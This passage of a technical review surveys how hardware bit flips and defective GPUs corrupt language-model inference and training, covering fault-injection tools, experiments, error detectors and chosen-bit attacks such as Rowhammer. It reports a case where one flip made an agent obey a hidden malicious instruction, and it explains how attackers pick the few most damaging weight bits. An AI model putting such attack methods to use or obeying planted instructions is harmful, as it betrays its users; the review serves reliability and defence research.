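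Between 93.3% and 95.2% of the faults had no significant effect on accuracy. The rest either produced NaN or infinity immediately or made training accuracy collapse within two steps. Most of the immediate failures came from wires stuck at 1 in the top two exponent bits. To detect faults, He's method compares each rise in the loss with a limit calculated in advance, and it caught every collapse.

He did not report the slow, silent damage that Tyagi and colleagues found, partly because he counted a loss of accuracy below 2% as insignificant. Between 28% and 41% of the runs had such a loss. The study also directly modelled only about 14% of the accelerator's wires, though he argues that faults in most of the others would have similar effects.

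### One defect, small models and a closed design

Tyagi and colleagues allow only one defect per run. This is reasonable for 16 GPUs, but by Meta's estimate, a cluster the size of Llama 3's would contain more than a dozen faulty GPUs. If these fail rarely and at different steps, studying them one at a time may still be a good approximation. The approximation would be worse if several failed on the same kind of data, because their errors could coincide.

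It's also unclear how the results would change for larger models. In FP16, the share of runs with changed perplexity rose from 11.0% for GPT-2 Small to 13.8% for GPT-2 Medium, which suggests that faults may silently damage larger models more often. But large models train on many more than 16 GPUs, so averaging dilutes a moderate error from any one GPU much more.

Placing faults in proportion to area assumes that every part of the chip is equally likely to fail. In their study of control circuits, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues argue that constant use makes the fetch and decode circuits age faster. These circuits work on every instruction, whereas a floating-point unit is busy for about 10% to 40% of instructions. The fetch and decode circuits each take up only about 7% of the area of one floating-point unit, so sampling by area would rarely select them.

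Researchers outside NVIDIA can't rerun the H100 simulations because the chip's RTL isn't public. They can use open designs such as Gemmini and NVDLA, but these differ greatly from an H100. Operators could still test the signatures by checking whether their own defective GPUs produce wrong values in similar patterns. Errors from ByteDance's faulty matrix unit allow a partial comparison. They recurred at regular intervals, as in Tung and colleagues' simulations, but mostly in runs of four neighbouring values instead of three-by-three patches.

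## Bit flips injected in software during inference

Circuit simulation is too slow to run a whole language model, so researchers usually study how hardware faults change its answers by flipping bits in software while the model runs on a healthy GPU. Most random flips leave the answer unchanged, and flips in a single exponent bit cause much of the harm. These results apply only once a wrong value has reached the model, and ECC usually prevents that for stored weights.

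Earlier studies of this kind mostly used image classifiers, which give one answer per image. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early error can change everything after it.

### How the tools change a value

PyTorch lets programmers attach a function, called a hook, to any layer of a network. A hook that runs after the layer can flip a bit in its output, and one that runs before it can flip a bit in its weights. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) uses hooks in its tool LLMFI, which slows inference by about 10% to 15%.

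In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flip many bits at once by generating a map that marks each bit to flip. PyTorch can't apply bitwise operations to floating-point numbers, so their tool, LLMEI, treats the stored bits as integers while it applies the map. They report that this makes injection more than 1,000 times faster.

These tools can change only the numbers in a network, whereas NVBitFI corrupts the results of instructions. It first runs the program to list possible injection sites, then runs it again and corrupts the result of a randomly chosen instruction, according to *MPGemmFI* (2023), which extends the tool to target matrix multiplications. NVBitFI can flip one bit or two adjacent bits, or replace the result with zero or a random value. It needs no source code, according to the *NVBitFI* paper, so it also works on NVIDIA's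 closed matrix libraries.

Most tools flip bits at only a small sample of the possible sites. *BitIR* (2026), a tool for GPUs from different manufacturers, tests every site in a set of benchmark programs. Testing every site would be infeasible for a language model, because summarising a single passage can take trillions of instructions.

### One campaign, step by step

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, made over 13 million injections in about 4,800 GPU-hours. Their procedure was as follows:

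1. Run the intact model and record its score. The model always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt gives the same answer each time.
2. Choose a random block, a number within one of its layers, and the bits to flip. For a fault in an activation, also choose the token during whose calculation it occurs.
3. Run the model again with the flip.
4. Classify the result. In multiple-choice and maths tasks, a correct final answer counts as masked and a wrong one as silent corruption. For translations and summaries, divide the quality score by the score of the intact model.
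5. Restore the original bits and repeat with a new site. The group did this 1,000 times for each multiple-choice or maths question.
6. Calculate the margin of error.

If a share p of n runs has a certain outcome, the margin at 95% confidence is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error uses a multiplier of 2.58 for 99% confidence, instead of 1.96 for 95%. *GPU Reliability Assessment* (Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2024) used 3,000 injections per experiment, which gives a margin of at most 2.35 percentage points at 99% confidence. For an outcome that occurs in 1% of runs, the margin is about 0.47 points, almost half the rate.

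The margin of error accounts only for the random choice of injection sites. A very precise result can still be wrong about real hardware if physical faults occur in different places or patterns from the injected ones.

On average, the faults lowered the models' scores by 2.28%, and the worst case was a drop of 13.09%.

### Flips in GPU instructions

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, used a modified NVBitFI on an A100. They tested six models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on six sets of language tasks. The main experiment had 4,000 runs per model, with one to eight flips per run, and several others had 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model.

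A single flip crashed the program or changed its output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. If each flip acts independently, the expected figure for eight is

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86

The additional flips therefore seem to have acted mostly as separate chances of failure.

Most failures from single bit flips were crashes. An experiment with 3,000 runs per model produced 200 silent errors, or about 1.1% of runs if that count covers all six models. Crashes are common because many integer instructions calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often stops the program. Wrong addresses also caused 11% of the silent errors. In one case, the GPU calculated the correct value but wrote it to the wrong place.

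The other 89% were numerical errors. Flips in the low and middle bits of a 32-bit register caused silent errors in about 1% of runs or fewer. Flips in bit 30, the highest exponent bit, caused them in 23.4% of runs for GPT-2 and 24.2% for Llama 3.2. One such flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷.

Chai and colleagues also rank tasks by how well they withstand faults, but the ranking is weak because NVBitFI was so slow that they used single examples from each dataset. They rate GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as relatively robust, but it was the most vulnerable task in the much larger campaign by Sun and colleagues. The two groups also count errors differently. Chai and colleagues treat any changed token as silent corruption, even if the answer is still correct.

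### Prompt processing and token generation

A language model first processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache. It then generates the answer one token at a time, using the cache at each step. LLMFI can inject faults into either stage and treats the step that produces the first token of the answer separately.

Huang, Di and Li tested Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek 7B and Gemma 7B on 13 tasks, using about 3,000 GPU-hours. They flipped one bit at a time in FP16 numbers, with ten injections per question for each stage and type of fault. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models lost on average in three of the tasks:

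| Task and accuracy without faults | Flipped value | Prompt | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions (83.71%) | Activation | 0.90 | 4.24 | 0.00 |
| | Weight | 1.66 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| GSM8K, maths (61.22%) | Activation | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| | Weight | 1.93 | 2.20 | 0.99 |
| HumanEval, programming (42.43%) | Activation | 2.25 | 3.95 | 0.44 |
| | Weight | 4.20 | 5.00 | 0.58 |

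The zeros for BoolQ follow from the test's design, because the first token already contains the answer. The HumanEval settings allowed up to 512 tokens, so some of the later faults may have occurred after the model had finished its program.

The first token is the most sensitive step in most rows, but in practice most harmful faults would occur at other steps. The experiment injected the same number of faults into each stage, whereas real faults occur roughly in proportion to the time each stage takes. If a HumanEval answer has 500 tokens that each take equally long, a random activation fault during generation has a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the first token. The first token therefore contributes 3.95/500, or about 0.008 points, to the expected loss. The later tokens contribute about 0.44 points, more than 50 times as much.

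The damage also depends on where in the model the fault occurs. Activation flips in the last three or four blocks did more damage than flips in earlier blocks, probably because fewer layers remained to dilute the error. Direct flips in the KV cache lowered scores on a set of science questions by only 0.23 to 0.78 points, but flips in the cache of one layer of Phi cut its accuracy from 85.20% to 73.33%.

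### Weights and activations

A wrong weight usually spreads further than a wrong activation. A layer calculates Y = XW, where each row of X represents one token. If the weight in row k and column j of W is wrong by δ, the output for token i is wrong by

Xᵢₖ × δ

in column j. This happens for every token, so the whole column of Y can be wrong. A flip in one number of Y affects only one token at first, and the normalisation step that follows may suppress it.

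In a maths test by Sun and colleagues, flips in weights garbled 13.28% of outputs, compared with about 1% for flips in activations. Activation flips can be the more harmful kind when a fault acts only briefly. At the first token of BoolQ answers, they reduced accuracy seven times as much as weight flips did. Huang and colleagues point out that the model processes only one token in this step, so a wrong weight has little opportunity to do harm.

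The two groups disagree about mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Huang and colleagues found one such model more robust to weight flips than an ordinary model, because many flips hit weights that the model never used. Sun and colleagues found another slightly more vulnerable than an ordinary model on multiple-choice questions. An error can spread to the router, which assigns tokens to experts, and make it choose the wrong ones. Each group compared only one pair of models, so the results may differ because of the particular models tested.

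### Number formats

Both groups found that BF16 was the most vulnerable format and that FP16, which has a shorter exponent, was the most robust of the floating-point formats. FP32 has the same exponent range as BF16, but a random flip is half as likely to hit its highest exponent bit because an FP32 number has twice as many bits. Versions of Qwen2.5-7B with four-bit and eight-bit integer weights kept nearly all of their accuracy.

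A single bit position can account for most of the average accuracy loss from random bit flips. When Huang and colleagues flipped only the highest exponent bit during prompt processing, Phi's accuracy on BoolQ fell from 84.0% to 62.8%. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so random flips should lower accuracy by about 21.2/16, or 1.3 points, even if flips in the other 15 bits do no harm. The measured loss was also 1.3 points, so an experiment that left out the highest exponent bit would have found almost no loss.

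### When the answer leads to an action

A wrong output matters more if a model controls other software. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) reports 6,814 runs of models as agents, including more than 4,300 with two flipped bits in one weight. On a set of smart-home tasks, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%.

Agents sometimes noticed and corrected a failed command, but they never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit. Across all tasks, the faults increased the number of generated tokens by 38%, and these runs accounted for 96% of the increase. An operator could catch many of these faults by watching for unusually long, repetitive outputs.

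Some faults were much harder to notice. One flip had made an agent obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data. When the group tested this flip on the whole benchmark, the success rate of such attacks rose from 31% to 43%, while the agent's performance on its normal tasks did not fall. This flip was a rare case, since random flips had almost no effect on the attack success rate on average.

### What a bit error rate means for a large model

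Wen and colleagues flipped between one in a trillion and one in 10,000 of all weight bits. They tested three reasoning models on competition maths and models with 1 to 8 billion weights on programming tasks. They ran ten trials for each setting, and the experiments took 3,200 GPU-hours.

The damaged answers fell into four types: garbled text, a switch of language, faulty reasoning, and an answer that stops too early. Faulty reasoning was the most common type at the lowest error rates, and garbled text was the most common at the highest. In the programming tasks, all damaged answers were garbled text at error rates above 10⁻⁹.

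The expected number of flips explains much of this pattern. At a rate of 10⁻⁹, a model with seven billion 16-bit weights has about 112 flips on average, seven of them in a weight's highest exponent bit, so a collapse is unsurprising, especially in BF16. At 10⁻¹², the average is only 0.11 flips, and about nine trials in ten contain none. Most of the faulty reasoning at that rate must therefore be ordinary mistakes by an undamaged model.

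At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁶, the same model has about 112,000 flips at once, whereas a particle strike typically flips one bit or a few neighbouring ones. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* cites a neutron error rate of around 10⁻¹⁵ per bit per hour or less for one type of on-chip memory. At 10⁻¹⁵, one bit in a million would flip in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, even if nothing repaired or overwrote the data.

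ECC makes the scenario even less realistic. The weights fill 1.75 billion SECDED words. With independent flips at a rate of 10⁻⁶, the code would correct nearly all of the 112,000 flipped bits. Four or five words would contain two flips, and the GPU would report an uncorrectable error and normally end the job. The chance that any word had three flips would be about one in 10,000, so the model would almost never run with a wrong weight.

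### Low-voltage chips and edge devices

High bit error rates can be realistic for chips that run below their rated voltage to save energy. Each memory cell needs a minimum voltage, which varies slightly between cells because of manufacturing differences. As the voltage drops, the cells that need the most voltage fail first. The same cells tend to fail repeatedly, so engineers can map the errors on each chip.

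Wen and colleagues give a bit error rate of 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for on-chip memory at reduced voltage, citing a 2017 study by Ganapathy and colleagues. The binary transformer study assumed that up to 10% of bits were wrong, also based on measurements at low voltage. A bit error rate therefore means little without the chip and voltage it applies to.

The three 2026 inference studies all chose bits at random. Using a measured error map could give quite different results. On-chip memory is usually much smaller than a language model, so the weights pass through it in pieces. With a 14 GB model and 50 MB of memory, each cell holds about 280 different bits in turn, so one weak cell can damage many weights. Suppose the cell always holds the highest exponent bit of a weight. If it is stuck at 0, it does little or no harm, because that bit is already 0 in nearly all weights, but if it is stuck at 1, it could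 make all 280 weights enormous. Random flips at the same average rate would not reproduce this difference.

Low voltage can also make arithmetic circuits too slow. *ReaLM* (2025), a method for protecting language-model inference, models the resulting timing errors as random bit flips in calculations and assumes that ECC protects the memory. It leaves out permanent faults on the grounds that they are fairly easy to detect. But ByteDance took about a year after deployment to find many defective GPUs, which suggests that such faults are not so easy to detect.

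Chen, Tan and colleagues point out in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs* that some edge devices and older computers have no ECC. On these machines, a single flip in a stored weight can reach the model, so the LLMFI experiments with weights apply fairly directly. But the lack of ECC does not make bits flip more often, so a device at normal voltage would be more likely to have one wrong weight than thousands.

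### Assumptions about ECC and fault sites

Sun and colleagues accounted for ECC by flipping two bits in the same weight, since a SECDED code can't correct two errors in a word. Rubey and colleagues did the same. But SECDED detects every double error, so a real GPU would normally stop the model before it gave a wrong answer.

Instruction-level fault injection has a different problem, because it always corrupts a value that the program is using. A particle can also hit an unused register or a cache line that the program never reads again. Yang and colleagues compared NVBitFI with a simulation of faults in a GPU's registers and caches, using 11 general-purpose programs. The two methods ranked 42% of program pairs in opposite order of vulnerability. For one matrix program, 74.47% of NVBitFI's injections caused silent errors, while the simulated hardware faults rarely did.

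Flipping one bit in one thread can also understate how severe faults are. In the neutron study of YOLOv3, a broader mix of faults caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as single flips did. *Demystifying GPU Reliability* found that injection tools also underpredict crashes by orders of magnitude, because most crashes begin in circuits that the tools can't reach.

### From conditional results to failure rates

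Fault injection runs measure how likely a fault is to cause a failure once it has occurred. To estimate how often a machine will fail, one has to multiply this probability by the rate at which the fault occurs and add up the results for all types of fault, as Hari and colleagues did with their beam data.

Suppose a GPU has one gigabit of unprotected on-chip memory and each bit flips at a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per hour. The memory then has one flip per million hours, or 1,000 FIT. If 1.1% of flips silently change an answer, as in the instruction experiments, the GPU has a silent error rate of 11 FIT. A fleet of 10,000 such GPUs would have one silent error about every 9,000 hours, or once a year. The true rate would probably be lower, because the 1.1% applies to values in use and much of the memory may hold data the program no longer needs.

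This 1.1% probability does not apply to the defective GPUs found in production, because a lasting defect is a different type of fault that can corrupt many calculations, often in several bits at once.

The harm a fault does also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a computer without ECC answers one question per second and reloads its weights once a week. A flipped weight stays in memory for three and a half days on average, during which the model answers about 300,000 questions. If accuracy falls by 1.66 percentage points, as it did for weight flips during BoolQ prompts, one flip causes about 5,000 extra wrong answers on average. Most flips would cause hardly any, but a flip in the highest exponent bit could make a large share of the answers wrong until the next reload.

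## Bit flips injected in software during training

During inference, a wrong activation affects only one answer. During training, averaging or gradient clipping can shrink the same error, but the error can also enter the weights and the running averages that the optimiser keeps for each weight. In injection experiments, a rare, isolated flip usually does little lasting harm, but a fault that returns every few steps can slow or stop training.

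### One wrong value through a training step

Suppose a fault adds an error δ to one activation x, which a layer is about to multiply by its weights.

1. **Forward pass.** Each of the layer's outputs for that token is wrong by δ times a weight. Later layers may shrink the error or spread it to other tokens, and the loss changes.
2. **Backward pass.** The gradient of a weight is a sum over all tokens in the batch, and each term is x times the gradient of the layer's output. If the program saved the wrong x for this calculation, one term is wrong for every weight that multiplied x. A fault in the gradients that pass between layers can reach the weights of all earlier layers.
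3. **Averaging.** With N copies of the model, an error e in one copy's gradient becomes e/N. Every copy then receives the same slightly wrong average, so comparing the copies no longer reveals the error.
4. **Clipping.** If the length of the whole gradient, ‖g‖, exceeds a limit τ (often 1), the program multiplies every entry by τ/‖g‖.
5. **Optimiser.** Adam, the usual optimiser, updates two running averages for each weight and uses them to change the weight:

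m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

change in the weight = −η × m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ between 0.95 and 0.999.

Suppose a weight's gradient is normally about 0.001, positive or negative, and a fault makes the gradient so large that it equals 1 after clipping. With β₂ = 0.999, m jumps to about 0.1 and √v to about 0.032, so the weight moves by 3.2η, whereas a normal step rarely exceeds η. Because m loses only a tenth of its value per step, the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32η in total.

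The other average, v, takes much longer to recover. It is now about 1,000 times its normal value, so correct gradients move the weight only about 1/32 as far as they should. The excess takes about 6,900 steps to shrink to v's normal level. With β₂ = 0.95, it takes about 210 steps, and the corrupted gradient moves the weight by a total of only about 6η.

This may partly explain a result from real defective hardware in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* (2025). Pei, Lausen and Karypis raised β₂ from 0.95 to 0.999 on their 12 defective servers. The largest increase in final loss rose from 0.17% to 3.08%, and six servers ended clearly worse than the healthy one. But the healthy server's loss also rose, from 2.67 to 2.76, and they attribute the damage to less stable training in general.

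Clipping can fail when an error is extreme. Calculating ‖g‖ involves squaring each entry, and in 32-bit arithmetic the square of anything above about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ overflows to infinity. The factor τ/‖g‖ is then zero, so every finite gradient becomes zero. In a large job this could discard the work of thousands of GPUs for that step, while the optimiser still moves the weights in the old direction of m. Without clipping, v can become infinite and stay infinite, because 0.999 times infinity is still infinity, and gradients then no longer change the weight.

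### More than 300,000 short runs

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the three campaigns, in *Exploring and Mitigating Failure Behavior of Large Language Model Training Workloads in HPC Systems*. Tyagi and colleagues list it as having more than 300,000 runs and over 5,000 hours of computing, with transient faults in the forward pass, the gradients and the optimiser's stored averages. The campaign also covered distributed training.

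These totals imply about one minute per run, which is long enough to see a crash or a jump in the loss but probably too short to see slow damage. Tyagi and colleagues also write that such studies typically inject a single bit flip and watch whether training recovers, so they provide little evidence about a GPU that keeps making errors.

Faults in the optimiser's averages matter because each step reuses them. If a flip makes a stored v nearly zero, the next gradient restores it to only about a thousandth of its normal value (with β₂ = 0.999), so the weight's next update is about 32 times too large. However, these averages are in GPU memory most of the time, where ECC corrects single flips. Injecting a single flip into them therefore models an arithmetic error during the update more realistically than a memory fault.

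### Faults inside matrix multiplications

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) at TU Berlin injected faults inside the GPU's matrix units in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*. They flipped a bit in an input of a matrix-multiply instruction and restored the input afterwards. The error then spread through the real calculation. To imitate an intermittent defect, they kept the same bit and the same place on the GPU throughout a run, but injected the fault only in randomly chosen steps. They trained LLaMA-type models in BF16 on a single L40S GPU.

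The first tests trained a model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps, with faults in one step out of ten. Without faults, the final loss was 4.30 and varied by 0.006 between random seeds. Flips in the sign and mantissa made no noticeable difference. Flips in the three highest exponent bits produced NaN values, and flips in the next two raised the loss.

The group then tested each of the model's 15 main matrix multiplications separately. Almost all the measurable damage to the loss came from the ten multiplications in the backward pass. Faults in these raised the gradient norm from about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and sometimes to infinity. Faults in the forward pass never did this, although one forward multiplication produced attention scores as high as 3 × 10²⁰.

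The next tests fixed the fault in one backward multiplication and varied how often it occurred:

| Share of steps with a fault | Final loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

A rate of one in 1,000 means only about one fault per run, so the second row shows that training survived an isolated fault. It doesn't show what the same rate would do over 100,000 steps. In a separate test, a fault that lasted one step left the loss at 4.30, and one that lasted nine consecutive steps raised it to 4.35.

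All these runs took place during learning-rate warmup, when the defective servers in Pei and colleagues' experiments did most of their damage. The same faults might do less harm later in training.

### Immediate and lasting damage

A jump in the loss is a poor predictor of how much damage remains. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both the largest increase in loss during a run and the increase left at the end. They injected faults into two models with about 130 million weights, one part of one layer at a time. In 1% of the training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers in that part's output on one GPU and flipped four random bits in each.

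In the forward pass, faults in the attention queries and keys caused only modest jumps but led to some of the largest increases in final loss. Faults in the values and the feed-forward block caused larger jumps that mostly faded. Some normalisation outputs were also among the most sensitive at the end of training. In the backward pass, the fault's location mattered much less.

Query and key errors are hard to notice because they change only the weights that attention uses to average the tokens' values. The model compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to get a score for each, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2 and 1 give weights of 73% and 27%. If a fault raises the second score to 100, the second token gets practically all the weight. The model then attends to the wrong token, but the output is still a normal-sized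 value. An error in the value itself has no such limit and is more likely to produce a visible spike.

"Lasting" here means over a fairly short period. The test on SmolLM2-135M, one of the models, covered 814 steps, so at a fault rate of 1% the last fault would come on average about 100 steps before the end. The ranking stayed the same when the group reduced the rate to 0.1%, chose another layer or corrupted 1% of each output.

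This is consistent with the Berlin group's finding that forward faults barely affected the loss, because Xia and colleagues corrupted far more values at once and could detect much smaller effects. Final losses in SmolLM2's healthy runs differed by less than 0.0005, whereas the Berlin group compared its results with a variation of 0.006.

In the backward pass, the damage depended mostly on the size of the gradients. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has a BF16 exponent of 107, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 16 from 0 to 1 multiplies the gradient by 65,536. If the program first multiplies the loss by 2¹⁵, the gradient becomes 2⁻⁵ and its exponent 122, or 01111010. The same bit is now 1, so flipping it makes the gradient smaller. The program divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before updating the weights, so the scaling leaves correct gradients unchanged.

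This scaling can't protect the highest exponent bit, which is 0 in every number smaller than 2. The best scale also changes as training proceeds. In checkpoints of the Pythia-1B model, a scale of 2¹⁵ remained suitable from step 4,000 to step 78,000, after which 2¹³ was better.

### How the injected faults compare with real ones

| Study | Location | Persistence | Pattern | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
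| Yu and colleagues | Forward pass, gradients, optimiser averages | One-off | Typically one flipped bit | Typically one fault per run |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Inputs of matrix-multiply instructions | Intermittent, at a fixed place | The same bit each time | From every step to 1 in 1,000 |
| Xia and colleagues | Outputs of a layer's parts and their gradients | One-off, repeated during a run | Four random bits in each of 10 to 100,000 numbers | 1% or 0.1% of steps when comparing locations, about one fault per step when testing detectors |

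The Berlin design comes closest to a defective GPU because the fault recurs in the same place. It resembles the faulty matrix unit that ByteDance found with AEGIS, although that unit's errors depended on the inputs. In the Berlin tests, the training script injected faults at times that did not depend on the data.

TrainSDC's large but scattered errors are harder to match with a physical cause. A damaged unit or a disrupted group of threads tends to corrupt neighbouring or regularly spaced results, as in the neutron tests and circuit simulations. Flipping several bits per number is more realistic, since simulated circuit faults often also flip several bits. None of the three studies appears to have corrupted the positions and counts that programs use to find their data, although such corruption caused two of the crashes in *SDCs in the Wild*.

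Most of these tests injected faults at rates from one step in 100 to nearly every step, which is high for a whole training run. Google's figures for Gemini 2.5 imply about one corrupted step in 6,700. The injection rates are less extreme for a single bad GPU, because some of ByteDance's defective devices failed in every replay.

### Detecting a bad step and repeating it

The Berlin group's detector watches how far the optimiser is about to move the weights. For each group of weights, it calculates the typical size of the updates (the root mean square) and keeps the largest result, R. It flags a step if the change in R since the previous step exceeds

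μ / (α√ΔG)

where μ is the average change in R during warm-up, ΔG is the rise in the gradient's length before clipping, and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 0.05, a rise of 1 in the gradient's length puts the threshold at 20μ, and a rise of 100 lowers it to 2μ. The program also flags any gradient whose length is infinite or NaN. It then repeats the flagged step with the same data.

This worked well against the faults the group chose. They trained three models for 10,000 steps each and injected a fault lasting one to five steps about every 100 steps. They targeted the two multiplications where faults had caused the most harm and flipped exponent bits that rarely produce NaN values.

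| Model size | Loss without faults | With faults | With faults and repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million weights | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion weights | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Small, plausible errors would mostly escape this detector. If a fault doesn't increase the gradient's length, ΔG is zero and the threshold becomes infinite, so the program can't flag the step however much R changes. An error in a single weight's gradient also hardly affects R, because R averages over a large group of weights. The detector would probably miss a tensor-core fault that doubles or halves nine numbers.

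Xia and colleagues compared several detectors on Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, using six GPUs. One of them was *ATTNChecker* (2025), which uses checksums to catch infinite, NaN and extremely large values in attention. The table gives the results for Llama, with about one fault per training step and 10 or 100,000 wrong numbers per fault:

| Protection | Increase in final loss, 10 wrong numbers | Increase in final loss, 100,000 wrong numbers | Slowdown |
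|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | training diverged | – |
| Watching for loss spikes | 0.0172 | 0.115 | about 0% |
| Checking for infinity and NaN | 0.0172 | 0.118 | about 0% |
| *ATTNChecker* | 0.0175 | 0.107 | 7.7% |
| Yu and colleagues' learned detector | 0.0168 | 0.094 | 13.5% |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.005 | 12.1% |
| *TrainSDC* | about 0 | 0.0006 | 1.7% |

With ten wrong numbers, monitoring the loss made almost no difference. *ATTNChecker* cut the largest jump in loss from 0.123 to 0.037 but did not lower the final loss. Training with the Berlin detector ended at a lower loss when 10,000 times as many numbers were wrong, presumably because larger errors are easier to detect.

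The comparison probably favours TrainSDC, since its designers also chose the faults. They used Yu and colleagues' detector through an adapter, without training it on the new models. The Berlin detector slowed training by only about 1% in its own tests. Its check takes roughly the same time at every step, so it may slow training by a larger percentage when steps are short.

TrainSDC calculates queries and keys twice and compares compact fingerprints of the results. It also checks how much the numbers grow within selected layers and compares each GPU with the median of the others. If a check raises an alarm, the program repeats the step. Finally, TrainSDC scales the gradients by 2¹⁵, which seems to account for most of its benefit in the test with ten wrong numbers. Scaling alone reduced the increase in Llama's final loss from 0.0172 to 0.0003, while checking only queries and keys reduced it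 to 0.0169. Query and key faults may last longest among forward errors, but gradient faults caused most of the increase in loss in this mixture.

TrainSDC's alarms also missed many errors. They caught every fault in the queries and keys but only 43% of all forward faults on Llama when ten numbers were wrong, and 86% when 100,000 were. On Qwen, they caught 41% and 78%. Many of the missed faults were in the attention scores and shares, which the program calculates just after it checks the queries and keys. Corrupting more numbers didn't raise the detection rate there, probably because softmax hides large errors as well as small ones.

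Even the test with ten wrong numbers rarely injects only subtle faults. If the four flipped bits are equally likely to be any of a number's 16, each number has a one in four chance of a flip in its highest exponent bit, so at least one of the ten has such a flip 94% of the time. A harder test would use only small mantissa errors or the modest exponent errors seen in circuit simulations.

Exact comparison can catch errors of any size. *SpareTrain* (2026) runs every operation twice, partly by using the recomputation that many training programs already do to save memory. It slowed training by 3% to 14% on up to 32 H200 GPUs. AEGIS makes similar comparisons in production with less overhead, but checks fewer operations.

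As with AEGIS, repeating work on the same GPU can miss a defect that gives the same wrong result both times. The injection tests could not reveal this weakness because both the Berlin group and Xia and colleagues switched the faults off when they repeated a step. Repeating the step on another GPU would avoid the problem.

### Does training tolerate faults by itself?

Tyagi and colleagues describe the common argument that training tolerates bit flips because it is already noisy, clipping limits large gradients, and millions of later updates dilute a single error. The evidence, including the Berlin runs with about one fault each, mostly supports this for rare, isolated flips. Rojas and colleagues also found that dozens of flips in a checkpoint often had little effect on later training.

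The argument is weaker when a new fault occurs before training has recovered from the last one. In the Adam example with β₂ = 0.999, the error in m takes about 22 steps to shrink by 90%, while v can stay too high for thousands of steps. The effects of faults ten steps apart therefore overlap in both averages, and the effects of faults 100 steps apart still overlap in v. In the Berlin group's longer runs, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average, for a total of 3,000 to 4,000 steps out of 10,000.

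At Gemini 2.5's rate of one corrupted step in 6,700, faults would waste only about 0.5% of training if each wasted the same amount. The true average waste per fault could well be lower, because the Berlin group chose especially harmful faults and had no healthy GPUs whose results could be averaged with the faulty one's. Rare faults can still do far more damage than the average. In the Harvard and Amazon experiments, a server with a very low error rate ruined two fine-tuning runs.

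## Attacks that assume control over chosen bits

Most fault injection experiments flip randomly chosen bits. Security researchers instead search a network for the few bits that would do the most harm if flipped. They assume an attacker could flip these bits, for example through Rowhammer, which disturbs a row of memory cells by repeatedly activating the rows next to it.

If L(S) is the loss after flipping a set of bits S, an experiment with k random flips estimates the average of L(S) over all sets of k bits. A worst-case study looks for the maximum:

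max L(S), over all sets S of at most k bits

The two can be very far apart, because a few disastrous sets barely change the average over a vast number of harmless ones.

### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan ranked the bits of a network's weights by how strongly each affects the loss. They flipped the most damaging bit, then repeated the ranking on the damaged network. They mainly attacked image classifiers with eight-bit integer weights, which they tested on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

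ResNet-18 normally classifies 69.8% of these photographs correctly. Flipping 13 chosen bits among its 93 million weight bits reduced its accuracy to 0.1%, which is chance. It took 11 flips to do the same to the larger ResNet-50 and 17 to the older AlexNet. Flipping 100 random bits in ResNet-18 lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93 million, so random testing would be very unlikely to find a set this damaging, even if a great many existed.

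Choosing bits carefully matters much less for floating-point weights. Flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight broke a floating-point ResNet-18.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) measured how flipping single bits affected the accuracy of 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped every bit in the smallest models and only exponent bits in the larger ones. In nearly all the models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters had at least one bit whose flip lowered accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value.

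The share of vulnerable parameters is close to half because the sign of the weight matters. A flip in the highest exponent bit can turn a positive weight into a huge positive number, which dominates the rest of the calculation. A negative weight becomes a huge negative number, but many networks replace negative results with zero after each layer. In one model that let negative results through, 99% of the parameters were vulnerable.

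These figures still imply that most random flips are harmless. If half the parameters have one damaging bit out of 32, a random flip has a 1 in 64 chance of hitting one. In a model that classifies handwritten digits, low-precision weights reduced the share of vulnerable parameters from 50% to 1–2%.

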